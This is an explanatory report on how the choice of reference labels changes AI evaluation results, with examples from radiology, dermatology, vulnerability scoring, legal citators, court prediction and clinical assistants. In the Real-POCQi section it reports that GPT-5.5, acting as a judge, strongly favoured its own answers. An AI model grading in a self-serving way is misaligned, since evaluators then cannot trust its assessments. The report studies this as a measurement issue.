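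They also used a model to look for doubtful labels. They picked four scans for which it confidently predicted a different grade from the original, four near the border between grades, and four for which it confidently predicted the original grade. A radiologist who had not taken part in the original ratings regraded all twelve. The new grade differed from the original for all four scans in the first group, and for three of them by two points on a four-grade scale. It also differed for two of the borderline scans and one of the scans for which the model had predicted the original grade.

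The researchers chose scans where they expected problems, so the seven changes in twelve scans aren't an error rate for the dataset. The second radiologist's grade is also one person's opinion. Still, the result suggests that experts could use their time efficiently by starting with labels that conflict with a model's high-confidence predictions. This would still miss any systematic mistakes that the model has learnt.

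Acne studies show how disagreement about small details can affect an overall grade. In *LENS-GRF*, Shahriar, Mridha and Islam (2026) built a model that grades severity from a photograph of the face and the marked locations of the spots. Three dermatologists had marked the spots on photographs of 148 people. One marked about 22 spots per photograph on average, while another marked about 13.

The researchers ran the same model three times, each time with a different dermatologist's marks. Pairs of runs gave the same severity grade for only 49% to 66% of the people. Shahriar and colleagues stress that this measures how much the model's output depends on the marks, not how often the dermatologists would have agreed on severity, because a dermatologist might overlook a few spots and still judge the whole face correctly.

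The choice of scale caused further trouble, because a grade of 3 in one system need not mean the same as a grade of 3 in another. The model had learnt from a dataset whose four grades follow the number of spots, and it graded 81% of that dataset's test images correctly. On 200 people whose doctors had used a different four-grade system, it got 35% right. The photographs differed too, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the scale from that of the images.

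An audit of the first dataset found fifteen pairs of identical image files in different parts of the training and test data. In five of those pairs, the two copies had different severity grades, so no model given only the image could match both.

### How analysts score a software flaw

Security analysts follow a more explicit procedure than most doctors who grade images. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale described earlier, they choose a category for each of eight components, and a fixed formula calculates the base score from those choices.

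| Component | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Whether the attacker can work over a network or needs to be nearer the machine |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control |
| Privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs first |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file |
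| Scope | Whether the attack reaches beyond what the faulty component has authority over |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data the attacker can read |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can change |
| Availability | How far the attacker can put the system out of action |

In version 3.1 of the standard, each category has a numerical weight. If the scope doesn't change, the calculation is:

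impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

Suppose two analysts score a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet, with little difficulty, from an ordinary account and without a victim's help. These four conditions have weights of 0.85, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 2.84. One analyst decides that the attacker can read and change a little data. Low harm has a weight of 0.22, so the impact is 2.51 and the score is 5.4, or medium. The other decides that the attacker could read and change everything. High harm has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 5.18 and the score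 is 8.1, or high. If the second analyst had instead rated the harm as low but decided that the scope had changed, a steeper version of the formula would give 6.4.

The arithmetic is fixed, so two analysts who make the same eight choices get the same score, and a difference in scores can be traced to a particular choice. Disagreements are therefore easier to locate than disagreements over an X-ray grade, but they still occur. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use the system and found inconsistent choices even for common kinds of flaw. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up, 68% gave different severity ratings.

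### Language models against official ratings

A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who report flaws in a company's software. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) collected 240 such reports from the Huntr platform and asked eight language models to rate them. The reference labels were the choices that the software's maker and the reporter had agreed on. These labels come from a negotiation in which the reporter has a financial interest, because more severe flaws usually earn larger rewards.

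Without extra training, the best models put 49.6% of the reports at the right severity level. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so newer systems may do better.

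Feng and colleagues examined four reports to find out why. In one, an attacker could overwrite files, which the report mentioned might lead to further attacks. The models rated the loss of secret data as high, although the flaw disclosed none. They also tended to assume the worst when a report left something out. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, and reports seldom contain the evidence to rule out every such route, as a low score would require.

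Some of these mistakes break explicit rules in the CVSS standard, so they aren't matters of opinion. Other cases are less clear. If analysts can't tell from a report whether outsiders can reach the faulty code over the network, they need a policy for missing facts, and two sensible policies can lead to different scores.

The official labels disagree as well. For three of these reports and one other, the researchers compared Huntr's scores with those in the US National Vulnerability Database, and three of the four pairs differed. One flaw let someone change an account's email address without a password. Huntr scored it 8.1 (high), and the national database scored it 3.5 (low). Huntr had counted a takeover of the whole account, which the reporter had never claimed. An AI that answered 3.5 would have matched the national database exactly but been two levels below Huntr's rating. Four reports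 are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but without independent ratings of the same reports by several people, nobody can tell how much of the models' 50% error comes from disputable labels rather than from the models.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested language models on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a scheme for deciding how security teams should respond to a flaw. An analyst answers four questions, about whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much technical control it gives them, and what harm it could do to the organisation's work or to people. A decision tree then assigns one of four responses, from keeping watch to acting immediately.

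The researchers used 384 flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had assessed. The agency's records cover only the first three questions, because the fourth depends on who owns the affected system. The researchers answered the fourth themselves for imagined organisations such as a power plant and a leisure centre. In the power plant setting, four low-cost models had unweighted kappas of only 0.06 to 0.10 with the reference decisions. One of them, DeepSeek R1, had a weighted kappa in the range usually called "fair", which means many of its wrong answers were close to the reference decisions. Three of the four models gave more overcautious answers than correct ones.

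A model that answered each of the scheme's four questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 41% of the time. Its final decision would be right somewhat more often, because different answers sometimes lead to the same response. The reference has only one set of official answers, so Al Haddad and colleagues could not compare the models' kappas with the agreement between two human analysts.

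People can agree on a rating and mean different things by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". His colleagues had all approved the wording, so a dataset built from the report would have recorded perfect agreement. But when Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

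### Judges who disagree

Appeal courts in many countries publish their disagreements. If three judges split two to one, the majority's ruling binds the parties, and the third judge may write a dissent explaining why they think it is wrong. A dataset that records only outcomes gives this ruling the same label as a unanimous one. Developers who also record the vote can check whether their system is less confident about cases that divided the court.

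A split vote among judges differs from a disagreement between two radiologists who read a scan separately. Judges on a panel hear the same arguments, talk to each other and comment on drafts, so they may end up closer than they began. High courts also hear unusual cases, because few people pay for an appeal if the law is plainly against them. The share of split rulings there is therefore weak evidence of how often judges would disagree over an ordinary parking fine or unpaid invoice.

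In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge ran a study for the US Federal Judicial Center that was much closer to the medical design. They sent 50 federal judges the files of 20 real defendants and asked each judge to choose a sentence. In an extortion case, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. The judges read identical files, so differences between defendants can't explain the gap, but they did not meet the defendants. Concern about such differences in sentencing later helped persuade Congress to introduce sentencing guidelines.

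Court records offer more recent but less direct evidence. Zambrano's models of French family rulings, described in the previous section, did better when trained on a single judge's rulings, which suggests that judges follow personal patterns. But each judge ruled on different families, so differences between the families could explain part of the improvement.

### Services that track precedents

A lawyer who relies on an old ruling needs to know whether later courts have overturned or criticised it. Commercial services called citators employ editors who read new judgments and attach labels such as "overruled", "criticised" or "distinguished" to the older cases those judgments mention. A court distinguishes a precedent when it accepts the earlier ruling but finds the facts too different for that ruling to apply.

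In 2018 Paul Hellyer compared three of these services, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Demir and Canbaz (2026), who turned his annotations into a test for language models in *Validate Your Authority*, report that the services missed or mislabelled a substantial portion of the negative treatments. The services often attach different labels to the same citation, and sometimes more than one label is acceptable. One editor may write "criticised" where another writes "questioned", and a lawyer would probably treat the cited ruling with the same caution either way.

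Demir and Canbaz first removed the citations that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous because reasonable experts might disagree about them. This made the remaining labels more dependable, but it also made the test easier than editors' actual work. They used Hellyer's correction wherever he had changed a service's label. If he had found several labels acceptable, they counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of them. Of the 239 citations in the final set, 46 had more than one acceptable label.

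Instead of adjudicating, evaluators can keep several labels for a case, so that no expert has to choose between two reasonable answers. Feng's team similarly proposes that evaluators in security accept any score a competent analyst could defend. But accepting more labels can reward guessing. If a scale had five labels and evaluators accepted two of them for every case, a system that answered at random would be marked right 40% of the time.

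Performance also depends on the number of categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label for 65% of the citations with the detailed set, and for 79% with the labels merged into five broad groups. The broad groups may be enough for a lawyer who needs a first warning, but they would not be enough for a brief that has to explain exactly what a later court thought was wrong with a precedent.

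The test has two other limits. It includes only citations that at least one commercial service had flagged as negative, so it can't reveal negative treatments that every service missed. The final labels also depend on one person's judgment, like those in the myeloma study. Hellyer's labels have the advantage that another lawyer can read the court's opinion and dispute them.

### What follows from agreement

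Good agreement shows that people can use a scale consistently. If radiologists in two hospitals assign the same grades to the same knees, a patient who changes hospitals won't seem to get better or worse because of the move. A researcher can also pool the grades from both hospitals. This consistency is valuable even if nobody knows how well the grades match the state of the cartilage.

Agreement alone can't establish how often readers are right, even if they don't share the same mistakes. Suppose two readers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 82% whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.1. We need other evidence about trained radiologists to be confident that they aren't wrong nine times in ten.

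Disagreement is more informative, because when a question has one correct answer and two readers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In the knee study, the panel and the original labels placed 28 of the 50 images in different groups. If each knee belongs in only one of those groups, the two sets of labels contain at least 28 errors between them, so at least one set is wrong about 14 or more images, though we can't tell which from this calculation.

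People can also raise agreement without getting closer to the truth. Dermatologists who receive a strict rule for counting spots will probably reach more similar counts, whether or not the count predicts scarring. Judges who follow a sentencing table will hand down more similar sentences, even if the table is unjust. A fourth radiologist could give another opinion on the disputed knees, but a surgeon would have to look at the cartilage to find out which grades match the joint.

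## Experiments that change the reference and score again

Agreement between experts shows how consistent their labels are, but not whether a different reference standard would change which AI system scores highest. Researchers can test this by scoring the same systems on the same cases against another reference. If a different system then comes first, a buyer needs to know which reference the seller used.

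The number of changed labels limits how far the scores can move. Suppose two systems each give a yes-or-no answer for the same 100 scans, and a new reference changes six of the labels. In the worst case for the leading system, it matched all six old labels and the other system matched none. The leader then loses six points and the other system gains six, so only a lead of more than 12 points is certain to hold.

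Some experiments change only the labels used for scoring, so each system's outputs stay the same. Others also change the training labels, which produces a different system for each reference.

### The image or the report

Developers of AI for chest X-rays can ask radiologists to label the images, or they can extract labels from the original radiology reports. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) did both for 650 examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images.

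The main comparison covered four findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), lung opacity (any area that looks denser than it should) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The consultants' kappas for these findings were 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports but 0.15 to 0.67 on the images.

Although agreement was higher on reports, the report labels still often differed from the image labels. For consolidation, the consultants' kappa on the reports was 0.94, but the kappa between report labels and image labels was about 0.22. Across 12 findings, the report labels were negative in 59% of the cases where the image readers had marked a finding as present, and the image labels were negative in 40% of the cases where the reports had marked one as present.

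The senior radiologist reviewed the conflicts and attributed many of them to missing patient history. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may call a pale patch "consolidation", while someone who sees only the image may call it an "opacity".

Fytas and colleagues then tested a large set of AI models against each kind of label. They measured how often a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and having more positive cases in the reference doesn't by itself change the result.

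For atelectasis, the model that ranked first when scored against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels. The two rankings were almost identical for pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history, with a correlation of about 0.96. One model ranked first both for lung opacity and on average over the four findings with either set of labels.

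The fall from first place to 13th may reflect only a small change in score, because many of the models had similar scores. The average score for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels.

The researchers also labelled 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset. This time they labelled the findings section of each report, where the radiologist describes what is visible, separately from the impression, where the radiologist interprets it. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.31. A developer who says only that the labels "came from radiology reports" has therefore left out which section they came from, which affects the score.

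Fytas and colleagues consider image labels suitable for testing whether a system detects what is visible on the X-ray, and report labels suitable for testing whether it matches the interpretation that guided the patient's care. All the labels came from radiologists at one institution, and neither kind can show which patients actually had a collapsed lung, as a CT scan might.

### Three guidelines for the same photograph

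Labels can also change when the written rules differ, even if the recorded findings stay the same. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes and follow a guideline to decide whom to refer to a specialist.

Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, turned several guidelines into computer rules about 24 findings, such as the number of bleeds and their distance from the centre of vision. Three of the texts say what to do with the patient: the English screening definitions, a 2017 guideline from the International Council of Ophthalmology (ICO) and a 2015 Italian guideline. Rovai and Rovai kept every reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase, and counted a text as deciding a case only if all the readings led to the same decision.

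In one public dataset, 570 eyes could be classified as needing referral or not under both the English and ICO texts, and the results differed for 153 (26.8%). The ICO and Italian texts gave different results for only 7 of 279 eyes. Inconsistent graders can't explain these differences, because a program applied every text to the same list of marked lesions.

However, the 26.8% assumes that none of the retinas were swollen. Some of the rules depend on swelling, which an ordinary colour photograph can't show. When Rovai and Rovai treated swelling as unknown, the English and ICO texts both gave a decision for only 147 eyes, and the decisions matched for every one. The texts still conflict for an eye without swelling, but a person with only the photograph can't tell whether that conflict applies to a particular eye.

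Rovai and Rovai also trained a separate image classifier on each text's decisions, again assuming no swelling. They used the 310 photographs for which the decision was clear under all three texts. The decision was to refer 54% of these under the English text, 70% under the Italian text and 72% under the ICO text.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy against English labels | Accuracy against ICO labels | Accuracy against Italian labels |
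|---|---|---|---|
| English labels | 92.3% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| ICO labels | 81.3% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| Italian labels | 85.2% | 91.3% | 92.9% |

The English and ICO labels differ on 55 of the 310 photographs, so a classifier that reproduced the English labels perfectly would score 82.3% against the ICO labels. The real English classifier scored 79.7%, so most of its apparent errors against the ICO labels reflect a difference between the guidelines. The classifier would still be a poor choice for a hospital that follows the ICO guideline.

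The photographs came from hospitals and show more disease than a screening clinic would see, so 26.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary screening. The rules also follow the texts literally, whereas human graders fill gaps in them. For example, the English text gives no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only finding is a fatty deposit outside the central area, but a grader would probably choose the nearest grade.

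Language models may fill such gaps too. Rovai and Rovai gave several models 13 descriptions of eyes that had no grade under the guideline and told them to apply it exactly as written. Claude Haiku 4.5, with extended reasoning off, assigned a single grade to 12 of the 13. Claude Opus 5.5 answered for all 13 that no grade applied. If a developer labels data with a model that fills the gaps, the guideline will contain no rule against which to check some of the labels.

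### Keeping the experts' disagreement

Dermatologists who diagnose a rash from a photograph often give a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the rash. Standard evaluations combine the lists of several dermatologists into one label. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) instead uses all the lists to estimate how probable each condition is and how uncertain those probabilities are. It then draws many plausible sets of probabilities, scores the AI against each set and averages the results.

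A simplified example shows why the score can fall. Suppose 100 similar photographs each have a 70% chance of being eczema and a 30% chance of being psoriasis. The standard method labels all 100 as eczema, so an AI that answers "eczema" for 80 and "psoriasis" for 20 scores 80%. If the evaluator scores against the probabilities instead, the AI's expected score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. An AI that always answers "eczema" falls from 100% to 70%. That is the highest expected score possible from these photographs alone, so 62% is only 8 points below the maximum.

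Stutz and colleagues found considerable uncertainty in a large part of their dataset of skin conditions. The standard method severely overestimated performance, and the scores could change by several percentage points. Their method also reports a range for each score, which a single label per case can't provide. But its probabilities still come from the dermatologists' lists, so it can't correct a mistake that all the dermatologists made.

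Evaluators can also keep the majority label and report results separately for clear and disputed cases. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists provided the human comparison. On all the images, the three radiologists' F1 score for an enlarged heart was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66. On the images where all five labellers agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.35 higher than Gemini 3.

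Such differences are hard to see in disputed cases because nobody can score well on them. If three out of five radiologists choose the majority label, another radiologist with the same habits will match it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On 100 such cases, that radiologist has almost no chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine out of ten radiologists usually choose the majority label, the chance rises to 99%.

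Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results this way, especially when overall performance is below 80%. But unanimous positive findings were rare in this dataset, so some scores for clear cases are based on few patients.

### A higher court as the reference

In law, an evaluator may have to choose which court's answer counts. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) explains that three-judge committees handle cases already covered by the Court's established case law. Other cases may go to a Chamber of seven judges, who decide by majority vote. A few reach the 17-judge Grand Chamber, the Court's final authority, either by referral or because a Chamber gives up the case. Most Chamber judgments become final without Grand Chamber review.

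Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model to read the facts of a case and predict whether the Court found a violation of the right to a fair trial. They accepted only Grand Chamber rulings as ground truth, so the Chamber cases had indeterminate labels. They prepared the training data in nine ways, trained on cases from before 2015, and tested on later ones.

The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means chance level. A model can't get a high coefficient by always predicting the more common outcome. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over seven training sets.

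| Training data | 871 Chamber cases | 34 Grand Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber rulings as they stand | 0.14 ± 0.03 | −0.05 ± 0.06 |
| Grand Chamber cases only | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.20 |
| Grand Chamber cases only, with extra weight for those resembling Chamber cases | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.17 |
| Chamber cases, each with the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.11 |
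| Each Chamber judge's vote as a separate label | 0.16 ± 0.04 | −0.06 ± 0.15 |
| Share of Chamber judges who voted for a violation | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.17 |
| Violation if at least one Chamber judge voted for it | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.19 |
| No violation if at least one Chamber judge voted against it | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.17 |
| Unanimous Chamber cases only | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.13 |

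Most research on predicting judgments leaves past rulings unchanged. Of the four methods that ignore individual judges' votes, leaving rulings unchanged did best on Chamber cases and worst on Grand Chamber cases, where its predictions were about as good as chance. Training only on Grand Chamber cases had the opposite result.

The reversal is weak evidence because there were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases. If a model's predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, its coefficient on 34 cases would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The best average, 0.23, isn't far above that. Results also varied widely between training sets, and each balanced set of Grand Chamber cases contained 116 examples, compared with 1,376 for the Chamber.

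The two tests also contain different cases, so more than the Court's ruling changed between them. Grand Chamber cases are longer, and more than half of those in the training data exceeded what the model could read, so the researchers had to cut them. The facts come from the Court's account after the ruling, which makes the task easier than forecasting a pending case.

Predictions for single cases show the effect of the labels more directly, because the text of the case stays the same. In one Chamber case, the average prediction was 0.93 (almost certainly a violation) when one judge's vote was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training data contained only unanimous cases. Steging and Zbiegień found no clear reason for this in the case itself. They present the experiment as an illustration of the problem and do not recommend any of the nine methods.

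### Two rankings of clinical assistants

Two studies of AI assistants for doctors changed the reference and many other things at once. They reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a specialised service that answers physicians' questions from the medical literature.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models on 500 questions from each of two public tests. One of the tests, MedQA, contains multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, so each question has an answer key.

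The other test, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses open-ended health conversations, each with a checklist written by physicians. A checklist might give 7 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, give 3 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 5 for suggesting an unsafe drug. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance gets 7 of the 10 available points, or 70%. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of three AI models graded the answers.

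heise online's *Medicine*, a news report on the study, gives these scores:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude's and OpenEvidence's scores on MedQA differed by three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, every general model scored more than 14 points higher than both specialised tools.

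The journal's reviewers worried about contamination, meaning that the test questions and answers might already have been in the models' training data. Oermann's team responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored higher.

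The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, is a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026). (This is not the Feng team that studied bug bounty reports.) It introduced Real-POCQi, a dataset of 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. For the study, 149 American physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialties. On each of five criteria, they chose the better answer or called a tie.

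The main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. Across all of each system's rivals, the difference was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria.

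| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 based on physicians' queries | 620 from OpenEvidence's users and 187 from HealthBench |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | An answer key, three AI models, and 12 physicians for the real queries | 149 physicians matched by specialty |
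| Physicians' criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness |
| Contamination | A risk for the two public tests | A smaller risk for the platform's own queries |
| OpenEvidence's role | A test subject, whose maker disputes the results | Supplied queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the study and apologise. Its cofounder, Daniel Nadler, pointed to the contamination problem the reviewers had raised. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the study after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that he and his colleagues stood by their results and had disclosed the relevant interests under the journal's rules.

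Contamination is a serious objection to the two public tests but a weaker one to the 100 added questions. UpToDate's criticism also applies to the added questions. The company called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their rating guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that physicians may also prefer general models because they write more fluently. Still, she and the physician Adam Rodman, who was also not involved, found the real questions the most convincing part of the study.

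The preprint is open to the opposite complaint, because OpenEvidence helped run the study and won it. None of the researchers work for the company. They set out the main analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

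The questions may also have favored OpenEvidence, because its users had asked them. Feng and colleagues write that the result should not be very surprising, because the company tuned its product for those users. As a check, they repeated the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence again came first, but its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14.1 points.

This check is the closest the two studies come to changing only the reference. Both used HealthBench questions, but OpenEvidence did badly when AI graders used a checklist and well when physicians chose between two answers. The model versions and the questions selected also differed, so the grading may not explain the whole reversal.

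AI graders probably aren't the full explanation either. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. With the three judges combined, their rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07).

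The checklist itself may have mattered more. Feng and colleagues argue that a fixed checklist sets in advance what a good answer must contain, while a specialist can judge what matters for each question. Direct comparison has a different weakness, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. When its answer was longer, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it came last.

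The verifiability ratings call for particular caution. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without the citations, and half of the ratings took about two minutes or less. Pairs of physicians who judged the same answers agreed little on verifiability, with a kappa of only 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 on the other criteria. OpenEvidence won on verifiability, but the physicians apparently did not share an idea of what the term meant.

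Physicians' preferences also don't show how many answers were wrong, because a physician could prefer the more complete of two correct answers or the less serious of two mistakes. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to check the claims in each answer against guidelines, trials or patients' later records. They can already do some of this with the published Real-POCQi answers. They could also grade those answers with a checklist to see whether OpenEvidence still comes first.

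## Records and outcomes from systems in use

Rescoring a system against a new reference shows how much its score depends on the labels, but the cases still come from a stored dataset. Once a hospital, security team or court starts using the system, people can compare its outputs with their own daily work and with what happens later. They can also check for mistakes in the records that supplied the labels.

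### Five tools in one hospital

The MIT Sloan Management Review article from the first section draws on 11 months of observation in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, gives the full account. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings about AI tools and interviewed the managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

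The managers began with the developers' published scores and the qualifications of the people who labelled the data. They then piloted each tool, using labels from the hospital's own experts. A score of 1 is perfect on every measure in the table.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Go further |
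| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outline by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Go further |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two radiologists in consensus | Go further |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue results or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

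None of the tools did as well as the managers expected. The brain tumour tool, for example, drew an outline that included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour.

When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the labels recorded experts' conclusions but left out much of how experts reach them. Lebovitz and colleagues call these two kinds of knowledge "know-what" and "know-how". Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards skipping that step as malpractice. In the mammogram tool's study, radiologists saw only the current image because the developers wanted them and the tool to work from the same information. The tool's published lead of 0.11 was therefore measured against radiologists who couldn't make their usual comparison with earlier mammograms.

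The managers also came to doubt their own labels. When they projected one of the hospital's tumour outlines on a screen, they disagreed about how they would have drawn it, and their field had several standards. One manager said she had no idea how consistently experts judged bone age.

A disappointing pilot can mean that the tool is poor, that the hospital's patients or scanners differ from the developers', or that the labels are unreliable. These pilots could not distinguish between the three explanations. For the two breast tools, the developers used biopsy results as the reference, while the hospital used one radiologist's reading. A reading is weaker evidence of cancer than a biopsy, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's mistakes.

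The managers took three tools further without settling how accurate they were. They considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so bad that almost any tool would improve on it. The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so they could tolerate some false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. The breast tools offered no benefit clear enough to outweigh the risk of new errors, and the ultrasound tool also made each examination slower.

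### How developers choose their labels

Developers often know that their labels are imperfect. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who build medical AI. Most treated ground truth as a working assumption. One, who trains a system to find anomalies in ultrasound images, said that a doctor may have seen an anomaly but not recorded it in the register. Another said that doctors have thousands of diagnosis codes but use perhaps a hundred.

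The researchers tried to improve their labels in different ways. One paid neurologists to mark the regions of the brain on scans by hand, which could take a day per brain. Another, working on breast cancer, preferred data from university hospitals because he had read that one hospital's assessments could be up to four times as accurate as another's. Data from university hospitals may have better labels, but their patients often have more complicated illnesses, so the system may learn less about patients at other hospitals.

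Several interviewees also saw a limit to copying experts, because a system judged against the doctor's reading can never show that it noticed something the doctor missed. The breast cancer team therefore gave more weight to whether a woman had cancer five years later than to the radiologist's reading on the day of the scan. Högberg interviewed only a small group, and people may describe their work as more careful than it is, but the interviews explain why two competent teams can choose different labels for the same disease.

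### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. It can kill within hours, and early treatment saves lives, so a warning is valuable. But no single test confirms sepsis, and several official definitions exist.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure from the chest X-ray comparison, on which guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.63, well below the developer's own figure.

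Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospital staff usually assign these codes after the patient goes home, so the codes are poor evidence of when sepsis began. A later study by Cull and colleagues also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, but it covered different patients, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

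*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first model. TechTarget reports that a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found an average of 0.65.

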